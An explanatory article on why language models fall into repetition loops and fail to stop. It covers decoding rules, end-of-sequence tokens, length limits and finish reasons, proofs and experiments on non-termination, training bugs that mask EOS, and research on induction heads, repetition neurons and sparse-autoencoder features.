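# Repetition loops in language model output, and length limits as a fix

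## How a language model generates text and how it stops

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It normally finishes by producing a special token that marks the end. Occasionally it gets stuck in a repetition loop instead, writing the same word, line or record many times in a row. The loop can continue until the surrounding software reaches a length limit and cuts off the output. Language models have long had this fault, and current ones still do. The crudest fix is to set the limit low enough that a loop cannot run far. How well this works depends on how the model generates text and what makes it stop.

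A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, describes a typical case. A user asked Kimi K2.6, a model that NVIDIA was hosting, how to set up software on a Raspberry Pi. The model reasoned sensibly for a while, wrote installation commands, and then began repeating exclamation marks. The user reported that such runs continue until they fill the context window, the 256,000 tokens of prompt and output that the model can handle at once. Another user could trigger the fault with one exact prompt and prevent it by capitalising a single letter.

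These are user reports, not measurements, but users of other companies' models have reported similar problems. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash gets stuck in infinite token repetition*, a developer describes Google's model repeating fragments of JSON, a common data format, until it reached its output limit. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a user reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got stuck on three hosting services and that they paid for the tokens. Arena (2026), a site that serves many companies' models, has a help page that tells users to press the stop button when a response never finishes.

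### Choosing the next token

At each step the model takes in everything so far, the prompt and its own output alike, and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token i with logit z(i):

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j]

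A decoding rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the step repeats with the longer text as context. A model that produces each token from the input and all the tokens it has already produced is called autoregressive.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the step with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and four candidates for the next word. The third column below gives the book's probability for each candidate. The logits are one set of scores that would produce those probabilities, and the last two columns show how temperature, explained further down, changes the probabilities.

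| Next token | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| the | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". In principle it gives the same text every time, although Columbia University's *COMS 4705* course notes say that tiny numerical differences can still change the output on large serving systems. Pure sampling draws at random from the full distribution, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time.

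Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, does not necessarily produce the most probable text. Suppose the two most probable first tokens are "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33). The most probable token after "all" is "the" (0.5), and the most probable token after "the" is "fish" (0.8). Greedy decoding picks "all" and produces "all the", which has probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. It misses "the fish", which has probability 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.264. Checking every possible text would find the most probable one, but the number of texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. A vocabulary of four tokens already gives about a million texts of ten tokens, and real vocabularies are far larger. Beam search is the usual compromise. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. With two partial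 texts, it keeps both "all" and "the" after the first step and finds "the fish" at the second.

Temperature changes the distribution before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature and then applies softmax. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses an equivalent form, which raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. At 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, uses greedy decoding instead. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it would keep "all", "the" and "your" and drop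 "that".

All of these rules work on the next token or, in beam search, on a running product of next-token probabilities. Raschka notes in an explainer on repetition that the decoding loop does not separately check for repeated paragraphs. The procedure is the same whether the model is writing a line for the first time or the fortieth.

### Three ways for output to end

The end-of-sequence (EOS) token is an ordinary vocabulary entry. It gets a logit and a probability at every step, and the text ends when the decoding rule picks it. If EOS replaced "that" in the table, pure sampling would end the text at this step 8% of the time, and greedy decoding would continue. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that a model will ever produce EOS. Chat models often have an end-of-turn token that ends a single reply in the same way.

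A stop string is text that a developer chooses in advance, and the software halts generation when it appears in the output. A help page from OpenAI gives the example "6.", which stops a numbered list before its sixth item. The software has to check the text rather than single tokens, because a stop string can span several tokens. By default, vLLM leaves the stop string out of the text it returns, and while streaming it holds back the last few characters in case they are the start of one. Stop strings can also serve as an improvised defence against loops, but only loops whose text someone has foreseen. In codeonym's forum thread *Gemini-2.5-flash generates infinite token sequences*, another user had seen Gemini 2.5 Flash write endless newlines or tabs, and planned to add stop strings for the most common cases.

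The third way generation can end is by reaching the length limit, the largest number of tokens that the software lets the model produce. The software counts the tokens and stops at the limit, regardless of the model's output. The default in vLLM's sampling settings is 16 tokens, barely a sentence, so a developer who forgets to raise it will soon see answers cut off. Generation also ends if it reaches the end of the context window, whatever limit the developer sets.

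Commercial interfaces report which of these happened in a field usually called the finish reason. OpenAI's *Chat* reference, Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* use different values:

| What ended the output | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished by itself | stop | STOP | end_turn |
| A stop string | stop | STOP | stop_sequence |
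| The length limit | length | MAX_TOKENS | max_tokens |

Anthropic has a further value for a response that fills the context window before it reaches the limit.

The first thing to check when looking for loops is whether the finish reason is "length", but this shows only that the software cut off the output. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to explain quantum physics in at most ten tokens, where the limit is too low for the answer even without any loop. It advises raising the limit or asking the model to continue, which is sensible for an unfinished explanation but would probably extend a loop. A finish reason of "stop" doesn't prove that the text is free of repetition either, since a stop string may have ended a loop, or the model may have repeated itself for a while and then recovered.

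### Speech and document models

Many of the worst loops occur in models that turn audio or page images into text. In these models, an encoder converts the input into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that represent short stretches of sound or patches of the page. A decoder then writes the text. The decoder is an autoregressive model of the kind described above, with the same logits, EOS token and need for a limit. In some designs it uses the encoder's vectors through a separate connection at every step. In others the vectors go into the decoder's context, as if they were the first tokens of a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the encoder and decoder are only loosely coupled, so the output can be much longer or shorter than the input. An ordinary decoder can therefore write ten thousand words for ten seconds of sound, although software around it could use the recording's length to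 detect that the output is far too long.

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). It starts from the smallest number of word edits that would turn one text into the other, as lecture slides from Aalto University explain. Divided by the number of words actually spoken, that gives:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If a speaker says ten words and the transcript gets one wrong and leaves one out, the word error rate (WER) is 2/10, or 20%. There is no limit on added words, so the rate can exceed 100%. If a transcript of a 1,000-word recording is perfect except for 2,000 surplus copies of "I think", it has 4,000 added words and a WER of 400%. If the other 99 recordings in a test set of equal-length files had a WER of 5%, this one would raise the average to almost 9%. A high average can therefore mean that the system made some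 errors in every recording or looped in just one.

### Four outcomes

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) indicates how often output goes wrong when the input is clean. Chen gave three models 500 competition mathematics problems, 30 times each, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. The models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and two NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, which write out long working before they answer. Of the 45,000 responses, 44,969 ended before the limit, and most of these were normal stops. A typical Llama answer, at that model's median length of about 463 tokens, works through the problem, states the result and ends with the EOS token.

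Long output without repetition can look like a fault. Two correct answers from Nano and five from Super ran past 32,768 tokens before they ended, and no response that either model ended on its own had a final stretch as repetitive as those of the responses that reached the limit. The seven answers were long pieces of reasoning, and a limit half as high would have cut them off before they finished. Non-repetitive output can also reach the limit before it is complete, as the ten-token account of quantum physics did.

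Non-termination is broader than looping. In practice it means any output that has not ended by a stated limit, whether or not the text repeats. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it in the reasoning versions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a non-trivial fraction of benchmark questions, they kept reasoning indefinitely without reaching an answer, which left their scores near zero when no limit was set.

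Some loops end by themselves. In *Endless repetition in output*, andypotato, a user of a speech recognition model, reports a transcript that repeats "I think" about 2,000 times and then continues with the rest of the recording. About one file in ten produced similar output. A program that checked only the finish reason would most likely accept such a transcript as complete. Chen also found five long Llama responses that repeated themselves and then stopped without being cut off by the length limit.

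Repetition is correct when the prompt asks for it. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) includes a comparison set in which a model had to describe an image in one sentence and then write a given word exactly ten times. A detector that looks only for repeated text would flag this output even though it is correct.

The remaining case is a loop that runs to the limit, as in the Kimi report. In Chen's data, 31 responses reached 65,536 tokens, and in 25 of them the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repeating pattern. In four of those 25, the pattern was a single token. Most loops may well end at the limit. Chen and Wang had five models write 1,800 pieces of structured text with a common safeguard against repetition switched on. They counted 167 loops, 150 of which ran to the limit.

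The frequency of loops varies widely with the model and the task. Chen's 25 cases are about one response in 1,800. *ExpConCAD* (2026) is about a system that turns written descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs. The paper reports loops that filled the context window in 8.5% to 10% of samples when the system ran on Qwen3.5-27B, and none when it ran on GPT-5.

Even when few responses reach the length limit, generation can take much longer. Chen took 73.6 minutes to generate Llama's 15,000 responses, and the last 11 accounted for almost 40 of those minutes. Six Llama responses reached the limit, and three of those ended in exact repetition. A fourth model, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, reached the limit in two of eight trial requests. Chen abandoned its full run after three hours, with 4,565 of 15,000 responses done, and never inspected those responses, so the number of loops is unknown.

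## Why decoding can miss the end-of-sequence token

A model can give EOS a reasonable probability at every step and still never finish, because the decoding rule may never select it. Take the earlier example in which EOS replaces "that", with probability 0.08, and suppose, unrealistically, that the probabilities stay the same at every step. With pure sampling, only about one text in 4,000 is still running after 100 tokens. Greedy decoding picks "all" every time and runs forever. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also runs forever, because it drops EOS just as it dropped "that".

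Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. Their definition of a language model covers older recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind most current models.

### Certain to end, but not soon

The argument starts with pure sampling. Before each token, the network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and calculates every logit from it. Common design features such as layer normalisation keep those numbers within fixed bounds. The logits then have bounds too, so softmax cannot push the probability of EOS below some constant ξ greater than zero. Since every step has at least a chance ξ of ending the text,

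P(still running after t tokens) ≤ (1 − ξ)^t

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the text is certain to end eventually.

That can take a long time. If ξ is 0.001, the bound after 1,500 tokens is 0.999^1500, or about 0.22, so up to 22% of texts could still be unfinished. The bound takes about 4,600 tokens to fall to 1%. But ξ could be far smaller. If we know only that the logits lie between −10 and 10 and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the lowest possible probability of EOS is about 4 in 100 trillion. Half the texts could then run past about 17 trillion tokens without contradicting the proof. Real models usually stop at sensible lengths because they give EOS much more than the minimum probability where a text could plausibly end, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

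Most decoders also discard low-ranked tokens, including greedy decoding, beam search, nucleus sampling and top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most probable tokens). Any of them can discard EOS. To show that this can happen at every step, Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network in which ordinary tokens always get positive logits and EOS always gets a negative one, so EOS always ranks last. Because the logits are bounded, pure sampling always ends, but a decoder that discards even the lowest-ranked token never does.

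This existence proof rules out a general guarantee that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k or nucleus sampling will terminate, but it doesn't show that trained models behave like the constructed one.

### The 2020 experiments

To find out, Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, the basic tanh-RNN and the more capable LSTM, on sentences from Wikipedia. Each network received the first ten tokens of a sentence and continued it. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

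| Decoding | tanh-RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Beam search, 2 partial texts | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Beam search, 4 partial texts | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding was by far the worst, and even a little randomness nearly eliminated the problem. The values of p are very strict by current standards. Chen, for example, used 0.9 and 0.95, as the models' developers recommend.

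They also fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, with 117 million parameters. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. This limit is lower than the table's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but real continuations in the data were rarely close to 500 tokens long. All these rates are weak evidence about current chat models, which are far larger and have seen a great many complete replies. They show that the problem occurs in trained networks as well as constructed ones.

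### Guaranteeing an end

The simplest repair keeps EOS among the candidates whatever its rank. For nucleus sampling, the new probabilities are:

q(v) = p(v) / [sum of p over the nucleus and EOS], if v is in the nucleus or is EOS

q(v) = 0 otherwise

In the example above, a nucleus with p = 0.7 contains "all" and "the", which have a combined probability of 0.77. Adding EOS brings the total to 0.85, so after rescaling, EOS has a probability of 0.08/0.85, or 9.4%. Rescaling never lowers the probability of EOS below the model's original value, so the bound (1 − ξ)^t still holds. Welleck and colleagues call this method consistent nucleus sampling, and top-k sampling has an equivalent version. With p = 0.2, it reduced non-termination from 0.13% to 0.01% in the LSTM, but only from 0.06% to 0.04% in the tanh-RNN. They attribute the remaining cases to the finite length limit, which cut those texts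 off before they would have ended.

This does nothing for greedy decoding, which would still pass over EOS unless it ranked first. The other repair therefore changes the model. A self-terminating model calculates the probability of EOS separately:

P(EOS at step t) = 1 − [s(0) × s(1) × ... × s(t)]

At each step, the network computes a number s from its hidden state. No s can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that the developer chooses. The probability of EOS is one minus the product of every s so far. Each new factor makes that product smaller, so the probability of EOS can only rise, and after t tokens it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Once it passes one half, EOS is the most likely token, so greedy decoding selects it and stops.

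With ε set to 0.0025 for GPT-2, the floor passes one half after about 277 tokens. The share of outputs that did not end within 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero, but prediction got worse. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, suspected that the steady rise was to blame. Their example is a pair of sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", EOS should be fairly probable. If the text continues with a comma, EOS should become improbable again, and a self-terminating model can't represent that. Their version keeps the floor but lets the probability move freely above it:

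P(EOS at step t) = (1 − s(t)) × [1 − (1 − ε)^t] + s(t)

Here s(t) lies between 0 and 1. The probability of EOS is at the floor when s(t) is near 0, and EOS is almost certain when s(t) is near 1. The floor still eventually rises to 1, so the guarantee holds.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with several values of ε. In the table, the perplexities and the shares still running are their averages over ten runs, and the two middle columns follow from the formula for the floor.

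| ε | Floor after 1,000 tokens | Floor reaches one half after | Perplexity | Share still running after 1,000 tokens, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 39% | about 1,400 tokens | 21.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | about 6,900 tokens | 20.86 | 0.22 |
| 0.00005 | 5% | about 13,900 tokens | 20.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | about 69,300 tokens | 20.69 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | none | never | 20.72 | 0.27 |

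The smallest ε doesn't raise perplexity, but it has very little effect on non-termination. The difference between 0.23 and 0.27 is well within the variation between runs. The floor this ε sets on the end-of-sequence probability takes about 69,000 tokens to reach one half, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. Even Chen's limit of 65,536 tokens would cut the text off first. The largest ε reduces non-termination substantially but raises perplexity somewhat.

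Although all its texts would eventually end, the original self-terminating model can leave more of them unfinished at practical lengths than an ordinary model does. With ε at 0.00001 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, 73% of its texts were unfinished after 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for ordinary GPT-2 and 21% for the non-monotonic self-terminating model. With top-k sampling at k = 2, every text from all three models ended within 1,000 tokens, probably because top-k always keeps a second candidate, while a nucleus can shrink to a single token.

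Pure sampling can instead end texts too early, because the small chances of ending at each token accumulate. The non-monotonic model's minimum end-of-sequence probability allows at most a fraction (1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2) of texts to run past n tokens. With ε at 0.00001, at most half get past 372 tokens and fewer than 1% past 960. That may suit short Wikipedia passages, but in Chen's experiment the median answer from Nemotron Nano was 1,890 tokens long, and 1% of Nemotron Super's answers were longer than 22,804. To let 99% of answers of that length finish, ε would have to be so small that greedy decoding could run for about 18 billion tokens before it had to stop.

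An ordinary length limit gives a firmer guarantee that generation will stop, with much less trouble, but the changed models can, when they work, bring the text to a proper ending. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, ordinary GPT-2 keeps listing ways in which a building was the first in the United States, while the non-monotonic version writes two sentences about its architects and size and then stops. Choi and colleagues chose this example from prompts on which the ordinary model failed.

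### Lengths outside the training data

A model also learns to associate EOS with the lengths of its training texts. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the training texts ended with EOS. They tested both on longer sequences and made them continue to the correct length, so that stopping at the wrong time would not affect the comparison.

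The networks trained without EOS were much better at choosing the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets ten times longer than the training strings. At a nesting depth of six, for instance, they scored 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the networks trained with EOS. Newman and colleagues found similar differences on SCAN, a synthetic task that turns commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. When the training examples had up to 22 actions, an LSTM trained without EOS got 61% of longer examples exactly right, compared with 18% for one trained with EOS.

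The networks' hidden states suggest why. In networks trained with EOS, these states encoded position in the sequence, even in the bracket task, where position doesn't help in choosing brackets. In SCAN, the hidden state stopped changing once EOS became the most probable token, which Newman and colleagues call a length attractor. When the network was allowed to produce EOS, it ended too early. When they blocked EOS, it tended to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones.

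When the required output is longer than the examples in its training data, a model may well stop too soon rather than run on. Blocking EOS to force a longer answer could also cause the repetition that a length limit is supposed to contain. How far this applies to ordinary language is uncertain. In German-to-English translation, removing EOS made no consistent difference, and Newman and colleagues suspect that natural sentences contain other clues to their length.

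Larger models can also stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews earlier findings that translation models can give too much probability to short outputs and stop early. It also describes captioning models that, after fine-tuning on long captions, keep writing when they have covered everything relevant, partly because the training has weakened their tendency to produce EOS. The paper concludes that EOS governs the balance between saying too little and too much.

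### Missing, masked and unrecognised end tokens

A simpler fault in many models that never stop is that they were never trained to produce EOS. The training texts may lack the token, or the training software may ignore it.

The second mistake is easy to make because many developers reuse EOS as the padding token. Training software adds padding to the shorter texts in a batch so that all are the same length. It leaves the padding out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that the model doesn't learn to write padding. When EOS is also the padding token, the software leaves out the real EOS at the end of each text too. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that a summarising model trained this way often doesn't stop writing. They use a separate padding token, and their final model learned to end its summaries.

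The fault is hard to see from the training loss. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user had included EOS in the data and the loss fell steadily, yet every output ran to the length limit. The cause was the padding setting. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) describes the same precaution as Huang and colleagues, which is to pad with a reserved or "unknown" token and keep EOS in the loss.

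The best evidence for how much this matters comes from Baidu, where Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) trained an existing model on another 200 billion tokens (*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*). Its scores improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. That drop is misleading as a measure of reasoning. On questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the model's extracted response began with the correct answer more often than before (69.25% of cases, up from 50.39%). But in 62.66% of those cases it kept writing after the answer, and the strict scoring usually rejected the result.

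EOS, which made up only 0.1% of the training tokens, was correctly placed between documents in the data, but the training code had left it out of the loss. Li and colleagues repeated the training with EOS included in the loss and changed nothing else. The share of answers that began correctly hardly changed, at 69.31%, but the share of those that continued with surplus text fell to 0.31%, and the BBH score rose to 66.44. This is strong evidence that leaving EOS out of the loss caused the surplus text.

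Even a well-trained model can fail to stop if the software around it uses the wrong special tokens. Chat models rely on a template of these tokens to mark where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Raschka warns that if the token that opens the assistant's turn is missing, or the end-of-turn token is wrong, the model may write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. He recommends checking the template before changing any sampling settings.

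The model can also produce the right token but the software fails to recognise it. According to Forgather's documentation page *eos and generate stopping*, the standard generation function stops only on the end tokens in one configuration field. It ignores the end token listed separately by the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Chat versions of Llama 3 have three valid end tokens and Qwen 3 has two. A developer who adds a chat template to a model without one should normally list both the model's original EOS token and the template's end-of-turn token.

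A token's name doesn't reliably show whether a model uses it to end a response. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) notes that Kimi-K2.7-Code normally ends a response with an end-of-message token, although its tokenizer also defines one called EOS. GLM-Z1 uses an end-of-text token, and also stops at tokens that mark the start of another speaker's turn. The paper's method for training one model on another's output treats these different tokens as the same event. If a response reached the length limit, the method adds no end token, presumably to avoid teaching the model to stop mid-sentence.

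These are all ordinary bugs with ordinary fixes. A length limit would hide them, and in Baidu's case a short limit would still have left junk attached to many correct answers.

### Stopping in current models

Current models differ greatly in how often they fail to finish. *GVS5H* (2026) reports how many of 500 attempts at coding tasks reached a limit of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna never reached it, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did 51 times and Qwen3.8-27B did 150 times. With a limit of 250,000 tokens, 26 of those 150 responses ended by themselves and the other 124 were still running. The share of tasks solved rose from 66.8% to 70.0%. The counts don't show how many of the responses that reached a limit were loops and how many were long reasoning.

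Speech recognition shows more directly whether a model can tell when to stop, because the recording determines where the transcript ends. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) tracks the probabilities that a speech model gives to tokens around the last spoken one. The model should become unsure of any further words after that point, since there is nothing left to transcribe. It remained confident after ordinary fine-tuning on example transcripts, but its confidence fell sharply after reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores whole outputs that the model generates itself.

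The paper also measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For utterances of up to eight tokens, the error was 0.430 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.198 after GRPO. GRPO also gave a lower error for longer utterances. These figures cover all tokens rather than EOS alone, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping. They do fit a suspicion that Welleck and colleagues raised in 2020 about ordinary training, which only teaches a model to predict the next token of someone else's text and never runs the decoder. They suggested training on complete decoded outputs instead, which GRPO does.

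### Endless text and repetitive text

Preventing endless output doesn't prevent repetition. Consistent nucleus sampling keeps the end-of-sequence token available but multiplies the probabilities of all the other candidates by the same constant, so a token that is very likely to continue a loop will probably remain very likely. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler can still enter a repetitive cycle, although it is certain to leave eventually.

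A model that misses the end-of-sequence token doesn't always repeat itself. In Li and colleagues' faulty model, about 60% of the extra passages began with the marker that opens a new web document. The model had finished the answer and moved on to unrelated text, as its training data does. Another response did loop, repeatedly subtracting seven days from the same date.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, therefore measure the two faults separately. For excessive length they count tokens. For repetition they use:

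repetition score = 1 − D(2) × D(3) × D(4)

D(n) is the number of different runs of n tokens divided by the total number of runs of that length. A response that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 0, however long it is. A hundred copies of one token contain 99 identical pairs, so D(2) is 1/99 and the score is almost 1, even if the model then stops normally.

The two faults often occur together. Even the responses that reached Chen's limit without an exact repeating pattern used very few different tokens near the end. One likely reason is that repeating a passage can make another repetition more probable, which leaves less probability for EOS.

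## How repetition starts and why it sustains itself

A model enters a repetition loop when it repeats a passage it has just written, and stays in the loop as long as it keeps repeating it. Entering and staying need separate explanations, because models enter loops fairly rarely but seldom leave them. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short prompts without a topic, such as "Actually,", and let them write up to 4,096 tokens. They counted a phrase of at least ten characters as a loop if it appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the output. Of roughly 250,000 outputs, 6.8% contained a loop, and more than 96% of those loops ran to the token limit.

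The share of outputs that entered loops varied between model families, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters on average, and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS after almost 7,000. These rates don't apply directly to ordinary chat, because Kwon and Zou left out the chat template. When they included it, the models often produced only a brief question about what the user wanted.

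### Why a loop continues

Each copy of a passage makes another copy more probable, an effect called self-reinforcement. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) repeated phrases in a model's context and recorded the probability of the phrase each time. The probability rose with every repetition for the vast majority of phrases, long or short, and even for phrases sampled at random rather than taken from human text. A model can hardly have learned from its training data that a random string of words tends to recur, so the effect must come from something more general than familiarity with the phrase.

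Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this under more controlled conditions. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and compared the probability of the same word with and without an earlier copy of its sentence. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". They then repeated whole sentences 100 times, using 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, from books and from a generator of random tokens. For every copy they recorded three things:

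- the average probability of the sentence's tokens
- the share of tokens that were more probable than in the original sentence
- the share that were more probable and also ranked first, so that greedy decoding would pick them

After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more probable. All three measures kept rising with further copies and eventually levelled off. They rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences that were probable to begin with. This helps explain why greedy decoding and beam search loop so much, since they produce probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly.

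The 90% figure includes tokens whose probability rose but stayed low. A token that goes from 0.01 to 0.05 counts, although the model would still rarely produce it. Xu and colleagues also supplied all the copies themselves, so the experiment measures what happens after a repetition, not how often a model produces one unaided.

The model isn't simply imitating loops in its training text, since only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data immediately repeated the previous one. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learns to copy whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared, because this is often a good guess for the names and set phrases that recur in normal documents. They suspect it then applies this shortcut to whole sentences as well.

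Their remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificial loops. It repeats a sentence from the training data until the text fills the model's context, and then applies this loss to each token of each copy:

loss = −log(1 − |p(n) − λ × p(n−1)|)

Here p(n) is the token's probability in the nth copy. With λ at 0.5, the loss is smallest when the token is half as probable as in the previous copy, so the model learns to make each further repetition less likely. Xu and colleagues mixed training on this loss equally with ordinary training, which preserves useful repetition such as names. The method reduced loops without worsening perplexity. It should help prevent the model from entering loops as well as staying in them, because the penalty applies from the first repeat.

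### The components that copy

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network of neurons then processes each position separately. Researchers have looked for the source of self-reinforcement in both the attention heads and the neurons.

Induction heads are the best-known candidates for the mechanism behind repetition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that came after it, and raise that token's logit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on model internals, gives the example of the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains a trace of the B before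 it. At the second B, the induction head uses that trace to find C and copies it.

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a loop, every token has occurred before with the same token after it, and each new copy adds another match that supports the same prediction. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that induction heads can come to dominate the logits, outweighing the other heads. But a model can't easily do without them, because they also help it pick up patterns from examples in a prompt.

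Two loops with identical text can involve different attention heads. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. The model fell into repetition in 82% of cases. For each of these natural loops, they made a second prompt containing the repeated passage twice, which led the model to produce the same loop by copying.

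With the copying prompts, the loop's text was improbable at first but quickly became probable. A few heads contributed strongly, and some favoured tokens that would end the loop. In the natural loops, the text was highly probable from the first cycle. Most heads favoured it to some degree, and none worked noticeably against it. Two heads were active in both cases, but in the natural loops they peaked only around the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions arise in some other way and then trigger the copying heads. If so, loops would start and persist through different mechanisms. However, they measured only how much each head favoured the loop's next token over its strongest competitor. They didn't switch any heads off, so the loops might continue without the copying heads.

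In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) switched components off. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with between 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the text began to repeat with its activity in the 30 tokens after. A few neurons became much more active. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui think the middle-layer neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons produce it.

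Setting these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most still looped. Making the neurons more active in normal text caused loops. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons may have switched the model to copying rather than made particular words more likely. But activating randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, so a model may enter a loop after almost any large enough disturbance.

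In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthened one feature at a time and called it a repetition feature if the output became repetitive enough. Strengthening all these features together produced very repetitive text, as expected from how they were chosen. Switching them off is a better test. The table gives the average repeat score on list questions, based on repeated single words, for the layer where switching the features off gave the lowest score.

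| Model | List questions: normal | Features up | Features off | Simple questions: normal | Features up | Features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Switching the features off reduced repetition on list questions, which produced the most, but did little for simple questions. Good prose also repeats words such as "the", so a repetition score of 0.15 doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. These averages don't show how many loops disappeared.

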